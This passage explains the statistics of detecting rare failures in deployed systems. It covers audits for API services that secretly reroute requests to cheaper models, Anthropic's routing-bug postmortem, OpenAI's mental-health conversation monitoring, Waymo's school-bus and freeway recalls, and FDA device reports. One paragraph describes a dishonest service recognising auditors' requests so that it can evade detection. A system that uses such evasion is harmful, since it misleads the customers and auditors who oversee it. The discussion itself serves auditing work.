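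Putting many questions into one request has a similar effect. Fang and colleagues ask obscure factual questions, such as the boiling point of a rare chemical, because a model tends to repeat the same answer to them, even a wrong one. Each request contains up to ten questions, all answered by one model. After two rounds of questions, the audit needed a rerouted share of 15% to 55%, depending on the models, to reach 95% power. Asking the questions separately would give more independent draws but require more requests.

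### When only one kind of request is affected

In all these experiments, every request the auditor sends has the same chance of reaching the substitute. A service could instead reroute only one kind of request, such as long documents or questions in a particular language. It could also do so by mistake, as in the misrouting at Anthropic that the next section describes.

Miao and colleagues treat the general case by letting the probability of rerouting, π(x), depend on the request x. Detection depends on the average of π(x) over the auditor's requests, while the effect on customers depends on the average over their own. The two averages are equal if the service reroutes requests at random, but they can be very different if it reroutes only certain requests.

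Suppose 1% of a company's requests are medical questions in Portuguese, and the service sends all of these and no others to a cheaper model. An auditor who asks only for random digits never encounters the change. The responses have the same distribution as before, so the test's power can't exceed its false-alarm rate, however many queries the auditor sends. Audits that estimate the rerouted share have the same limit. Miao and colleagues could estimate a rerouted share of 50% to within about three percentage points using 1,000 requests, but in this example their method would correctly show that the service rerouted none of the auditor's requests.

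A random sample of 200 of the company's own requests would contain only about two of the affected kind. The thresholds in *API-TAIL* require at least six high scores, so two affected responses would almost never cause an alarm.

An auditor who correctly suspects which kind of request is rerouted can detect the rerouting much more easily. Unlike a hospital, which has to wait for patients with a rare disease, the auditor can write as many test requests as necessary. If the service reroutes Portuguese medical questions, for example, an audit made up only of those questions has an affected share of 100%, however rare they are among customers.

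Auditors need fewer queries if they have even a rough list of the kinds of request that might be rerouted. Suppose that, for every kind of request, a telltale feature appears in 5% of responses from the advertised model and 70% of responses from the substitute, and that the auditor divides requests into 100 kinds. With a Bonferroni correction, seven queries of each kind, or 700 in total, detect a full replacement within one kind about 87% of the time. A random sample in which that kind makes up 1% of requests would need about 7,200 queries for 80% power. The 700-query audit performs this well only if the affected kind is on the list. If the service reroutes only Portuguese questions about children's doses, a category for all medical questions would dilute the change.

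A dishonest service could also look for the auditor's requests and answer those with the promised model. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple text classifier recognized all 13 of their plainly worded requests for random strings and three of the four disguised ones. They suggest attaching the request for random digits to a real task, so that each response begins with a few digits and then answers the customer's question. This would make the audit harder to recognize and let an auditor use random digits to check the kinds of request that customers send.

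## Rare failures in deployed systems

A service can also send requests to the wrong server by accident, and its operator may know no more about it than the customers do. In the retinal simulations, researchers created each shift and knew which photographs it affected. Companies that run large services have no list of affected inputs, but some have published detailed figures on rare failures and how they were discovered.

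### A routing bug at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a bug that sent some short requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for an upcoming feature, the ability to take in a million tokens of text at once. The responses to these requests got worse. The bug affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

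The company's existing benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not reveal the bug. Neither did engineers' spot checks or the practice of releasing changes to small "canary" groups of users first.

Rarity partly explains the failure. Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted responses were, but suppose that Sonnet 4 normally solved 80% of benchmark tasks and only 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that fall with 80% power takes about 980,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 3.2 points, and about 2,600 tasks in each period are enough.

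The bug went on for days after August 29, when it affected a higher share of requests, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic gives several other reasons. It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, so a degraded response could still end in the right answer. If recovery narrowed the gap in the example from 20 points to 5, the benchmark would need about 40,000 tasks to detect the bug, even if it affected 16% of requests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bug harder to reproduce. Two more bugs, introduced on August 25 and 26, produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the mix of symptoms looked like random variation.

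The company now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch routing errors like this one. These errors cannot affect an evaluation that bypasses the production routing, so adding tasks to it would not help detect them.

### Sticky routing and user reports

The routing was "sticky," meaning that once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests from the same user were likely to go there too. This concentrated the harm on some users, who could get one bad response after another. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the episode. If each request had instead had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would also have had a 30% chance of at least one misrouted request, but the other 44 would probably have gone to the right server.

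Sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same server, makes a server-specific bug harder to find with a test but easier to notice in ordinary use. If every request in a test run went to one server, 99.2% of runs would miss a bug that affects 0.8% of requests, however many tasks each run contained. The remaining runs would produce very low scores, which an engineer could mistake for a fluke. But the bug would affect nearly all the requests of a programmer who was routed to a faulty server for an afternoon.

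User reports revealed the problem, but slowly. Complaints began in early August, and Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. An example with invented complaint rates shows why. Suppose that one in 1,000 ordinary conversations leads to a complaint, compared with one in 100 degraded conversations. With a million conversations a day, a bug that affects 0.8% of them raises daily complaints from 1,000 to 1,072. If complaints normally vary by 10% from day to day, nobody will notice the increase. If the bug affected 16% of conversations, there would be about 2,440 complaints.

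Negative reports spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The cause of a problem is rarely clear from a complaint. Anthropic could have looked for the cause by comparing short requests across server types, since every short request on one type was affected and none on the others were. But someone would have had to think of splitting the data by server type rather than by a property of the request.

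One of the two later bugs occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Such characters are a nearly perfect sign of the bug, so a simple automatic check could find it with about 1,600 responses even if it affected only 0.1% of them. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The other bug sometimes made the software drop the most likely next word, but only under certain server conditions. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so dividing the prompts into subgroups would not have isolated the bug.

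### Mental-health conversations at OpenAI

User reports only work when users can tell that a response is bad. Someone with a delusion is unlikely to complain that a chatbot agreed with their delusion. OpenAI therefore needed another way to check how ChatGPT responds in the very rare conversations with people in a mental-health crisis.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. But a random sample of one million messages would contain only

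1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

such messages. The table gives the estimates for the three kinds of conversation that OpenAI studied, along with the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on tests made up of difficult examples.

| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Expected in one million random messages | Test score, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 100 | 27% to 92% |
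| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 500 | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% | 300 | 50% to 97% |

A sample of one million users would include about 700 people with signs of psychosis or mania, while a sample of one million messages would include only about 100 messages that show these signs. If these people write as many messages as everyone else, only about one in seven of their messages shows the signs. Reviewers who sample users would therefore have to read each user's messages for the whole week.

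If a model handles ten of 100 relevant messages badly, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 18%. OpenAI estimates that its update reduced undesirable responses to difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. Detecting a drop of that size, from 10% to 3.5%, with 80% power would take about 230 relevant messages from before the update and another 230 from after it. Reviewers reading random samples would have to read 2.3 million messages from each period to find that many.

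### Testing hard cases on purpose

OpenAI's first method is to test each model before release on more than 1,000 difficult examples of each kind of rare conversation, chosen because they are likely to provoke a bad response. Every example in such a test belongs to the affected group, whereas collecting 1,000 messages with signs of psychosis or mania by random sampling would require about ten million messages.

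The scores measure progress but not how often the model fails in use. OpenAI acknowledges that typical conversations are easier than its tests, which it designs so that its models don't reach perfect scores. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that the model responds badly to 8% of people in crisis.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a good response. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with an older one, GPT-4o, on 677 responses to difficult mental-health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the new model. But they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation. Collecting more cases reduces sampling error but does not resolve this disagreement. A deliberate test also covers only situations that its designers have thought of or already found in real conversations.

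### Oversampling with a classifier

OpenAI uses an automatic system to flag likely cases in real conversations. Reviewers can then oversample, which means reviewing flagged messages at a much higher rate than the rest. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.1% of all others. Out of a million messages, it flags 90 of the 100 relevant ones and about 1,000 others, so more than nine out of ten flags are wrong. OpenAI warns of this problem using the example of a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Still, relevant messages are about 800 times as common among the flagged messages as in the full million. To find 230 of them, reviewers would have to read about 2,800 flagged messages instead of 2.3 million random ones.

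The classifier's mistakes remain a problem. Suppose reviewers have time to read 10,000 messages and want to estimate how many of the million are relevant. If they choose messages at random, they expect to find one relevant message, which gives an estimate of 100 with a standard error of about 100. If they read all 1,090 flagged messages and a random 8,910 of the others, the standard error falls to about 33. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from messages the classifier did not flag.

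The classifier missed only ten relevant messages in the whole million, so there is about a 91% chance that those 8,910 unflagged messages contain none. By the rule of three, finding none is consistent with up to 0.034% of unflagged messages being relevant, or about 340 missed messages per million. The reviewers therefore could not rule out that the classifier misses most of the people it is supposed to find. To lower the upper limit to ten per million, they would have to read 300,000 unflagged messages and find no relevant ones.

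The messages a classifier misses may also have something in common. Suppose it flags 90 of the 100 relevant messages in every million, and the ten it misses are all in a language it handles badly. Before a model update, ChatGPT responds badly to one of these ten and nine of the other 90. After the update, it responds badly to all ten and is unchanged for the other 90. Bad responses nearly double, from 10 to 19 per million messages, while the failure rate among flagged messages stays at 10%. Pyeon and colleagues face the same choice of what to check when they divide scarce labels between inputs that resemble past errors and inputs that nobody has checked recently. Reviewers find more relevant cases among the first kind, but they can discover a new kind of failure only among the second.

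Changes to the classifier can look like changes in the users. If its false positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, it wrongly flags another 100 messages per million, as many as there are relevant messages in total. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates and that future figures may not be comparable with current ones.

### Waymo's average

Robotaxis show the contrast between a good average and failures in rare situations more clearly, because road crashes are better recorded than conversations. Waymo's safety page says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports this reduction and also that California barred the company's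 driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026. Regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on those roads.

The recent freeway incidents are consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, because it has driven too few miles on freeways, so freeway incidents cannot affect the figure. The figure also counts only crashes that injured someone, and Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

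Even a rare situation that did cause injuries could leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose that 0.1% of the miles involve some unusual situation in which the cars have 33.5 injury crashes per million miles. That is 50 times their current average and about nine times the human average. If the cars kept their current rate everywhere else, the overall rate would be

0.999 × 0.67 + 0.001 × 33.5 ≈ 0.70,

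and the reduction compared with human drivers would be 81% instead of 82%. The cars would have about 191 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles instead of 182, well within chance variation.

Splitting the data by place can help, but it quickly leaves few crashes in each group. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the American insurance-industry institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes overall across about 50 million driverless miles, but 4% more in Austin. The Austin result may be due to chance, because the sample there was relatively small and the whole study included only 64 driverless crashes. Waymo's own data, which cover more miles and count injury crashes, show 84% fewer in Austin than the human benchmark. For deaths alone, even 271.3 million miles are too few for Waymo to make a statistical comparison.

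### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and a stop sign extended from its side. In late 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the fault to a single software release. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

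Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring recorded the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded. In October, engineers analyzing an increase in such events found the cause. The company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

Counting how often the fleet's cars passed stopped school buses could reveal the problem, but the crash rate could not. The citations fell within about seven weeks. At roughly two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, and its average rate would predict about ten injury crashes over that distance. If one of the 12 violations had injured a child, the total would have risen only to about eleven.

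Outside observers also reported failures. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 in response to a media report about a car in Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because the fleet drove so many miles, the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred. The Austin school district documented 19 incidents, according to an NHTSA email of November 24 (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), while Waymo's filing listed 12 citations for the whole fleet. These counts aren't directly comparable, since an incident need not lead to a citation and Waymo counted only citations that it linked to this fault.

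Some of the district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing the extended stop sign. These cameras are an excellent subgroup monitor for this failure. They record only the rare situation in which it can occur, so the millions of ordinary miles don't dilute the evidence.

### Checking whether a repair worked

It is also hard to know whether a rare failure has been fixed. Waymo said a software update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

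A later case had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than human drivers, even though the failures continued.

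On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's update had fixed the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo had finished the update. This shows that the problem persisted, but the update may still have helped. Almost twelve months had passed since the update, compared with about two between the faulty release and the completed update. To compare the incident rates, regulators would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

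The freeway failures followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, issued after some cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. Waymo paused freeway rides after incidents in May 2026, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

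Another rare setting, a flooded road, led to a separate recall. On April 20, 2026, an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*.

California will lift its restrictions once Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. More ordinary driving would supply this evidence very slowly. By the rule of three, a company needs about 300 closures without a failure to show that its cars enter fewer than 1% of closures, and about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. It can stage or simulate closures, much as OpenAI writes difficult conversations. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and tested its software on them in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the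 crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But staged closures have to resemble the ones that the cars will meet, which vary widely.

Software updates make the evidence even harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Fortune that the cars may behave differently today than they did when they drove many of the recorded miles. In response to such objections, Waymo says that dividing the miles by software release would reduce statistical power. Pooling all releases is the best way to find out whether the service as a whole has been safer than human drivers, but it dilutes a fault in a single release. The release that caused the school-bus problem was in wide use for about nine weeks and drove roughly 18 million miles, less than 7% of the total.

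### Medical devices

Hospitals have a formal counterpart to the user reports at Anthropic. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions that involve their devices to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to the reports filed between 2010 and 2023. It found only 943 reports, more than 98% of which involved fewer than five devices. The more than 800 other devices had fewer than 19 reports among them.

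The few devices with many reports did not necessarily work worse than the others. Babic and colleagues point out that the manufacturers with the most reports may simply be the most careful about filing them. The database also doesn't record how often doctors used each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

The reports contain little that would help find an affected subgroup. All 943 lack the location of the event, 73% do not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% have no date. The form's categories of death, injury and malfunction add to the problem. A model that performs poorly on a rare disease or in one ethnic group works as its developers built it, and Babic and colleagues argue that such failures do not fit the usual idea of a malfunction. A doctor who sees one wrong result also cannot know that the model is wrong unusually often for similar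 patients.

Most reports about one device that identifies microbes from patient samples concern misidentified organisms. The device compares each sample with a library of known profiles, and many of the errors seem to come from gaps in that library. An organism missing from the library resembles a new subgroup that was absent from the reference sample. Each misidentification is also a definite wrong answer about a single patient, which makes it easier to report than a small loss of accuracy spread over many patients.

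Systematically comparing patient records can uncover what individual reports leave out. For example, Singh and colleagues found that two hospitals counted emergency visits differently, which no one would have seen from a single patient's record.

Regulators increasingly expect the performance of medical AI to be tracked over time in clinically relevant subgroups. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, compared the rules for AI heart devices in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found this expectation in all three. The FDA lets manufacturers plan certain software updates in advance, and the plan should connect each update with monitoring after release. EU law requires continuous surveillance of devices on the market and, where appropriate, further clinical studies in proportion to the risk. The EU's AI Act adds duties on record keeping,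 risk management and human oversight.

Ardic and Dinc also warn against relying on a single measure. A model can rank patients correctly by risk while its probabilities become too high or too low, so they recommend tracking both the ranking and the probabilities, along with the results at the threshold where doctors act. They turn the rules into templates for hospitals, including a dashboard that links each measure to a planned response. They present these templates as concepts that nobody has validated yet.

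Even when a rule requires subgroup monitoring, a single hospital may see too few patients in a rare subgroup to detect a failure quickly. If a hospital uses a model on 1,000 patients a month, a 1% subgroup contributes about ten. At that rate, it takes two and a half months to collect the 25 cases needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 50%, and 20 months to collect the 200 needed to detect a fall to 80%. A manufacturer that pools the results of 20 such hospitals would have 200 cases after one month. Pooling works well if a software update harms the subgroup at every hospital. But if only one hospital has changed its scanner, data from the other 19 dilute the evidence, and that hospital is in a better position to notice the problem.

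### Failures that nobody noticed

These cases are on record because someone noticed them, and unnoticed failures probably differ from them. The share of misrouted requests at Anthropic grew twentyfold before the company began to treat complaints as a sign of a real problem. On Amazon's cloud platform, the same bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and complaints alone might never have stood out. A car that passes a stopped school bus is easy to notice because it breaks the law in front of a camera. OpenAI found conversations about psychosis and suicide because it chose to look for them. But a model that gives slightly worse advice to speakers of one language, or misses a few more cases of one rare disease, might attract no attention.

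We therefore cannot use these cases to estimate what share of rare failures organizations detect, or how long a typical one lasts, because we can count only the failures that came to light. We also cannot conclude that user reports work better than statistical tests just because they revealed the Anthropic bug. A failure that a test catches before release affects no users, and the company has little reason to publish an account of it.

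Comparing the results of two independent detectors gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 30 school-bus violations and cameras on the buses find 20, with 10 on both lists. The monitoring caught half of the violations that the cameras recorded. If it caught half of all violations, there were about 60 in total. The two lists contain 40 different violations, so both missed about 20.

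Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that being on one list does not make a violation more likely to be on the other. If both detectors tend to catch the same conspicuous cases, the lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate also excludes violations that neither detector could record, such as those on routes where the buses have no cameras and the company's software does not recognize the bus.
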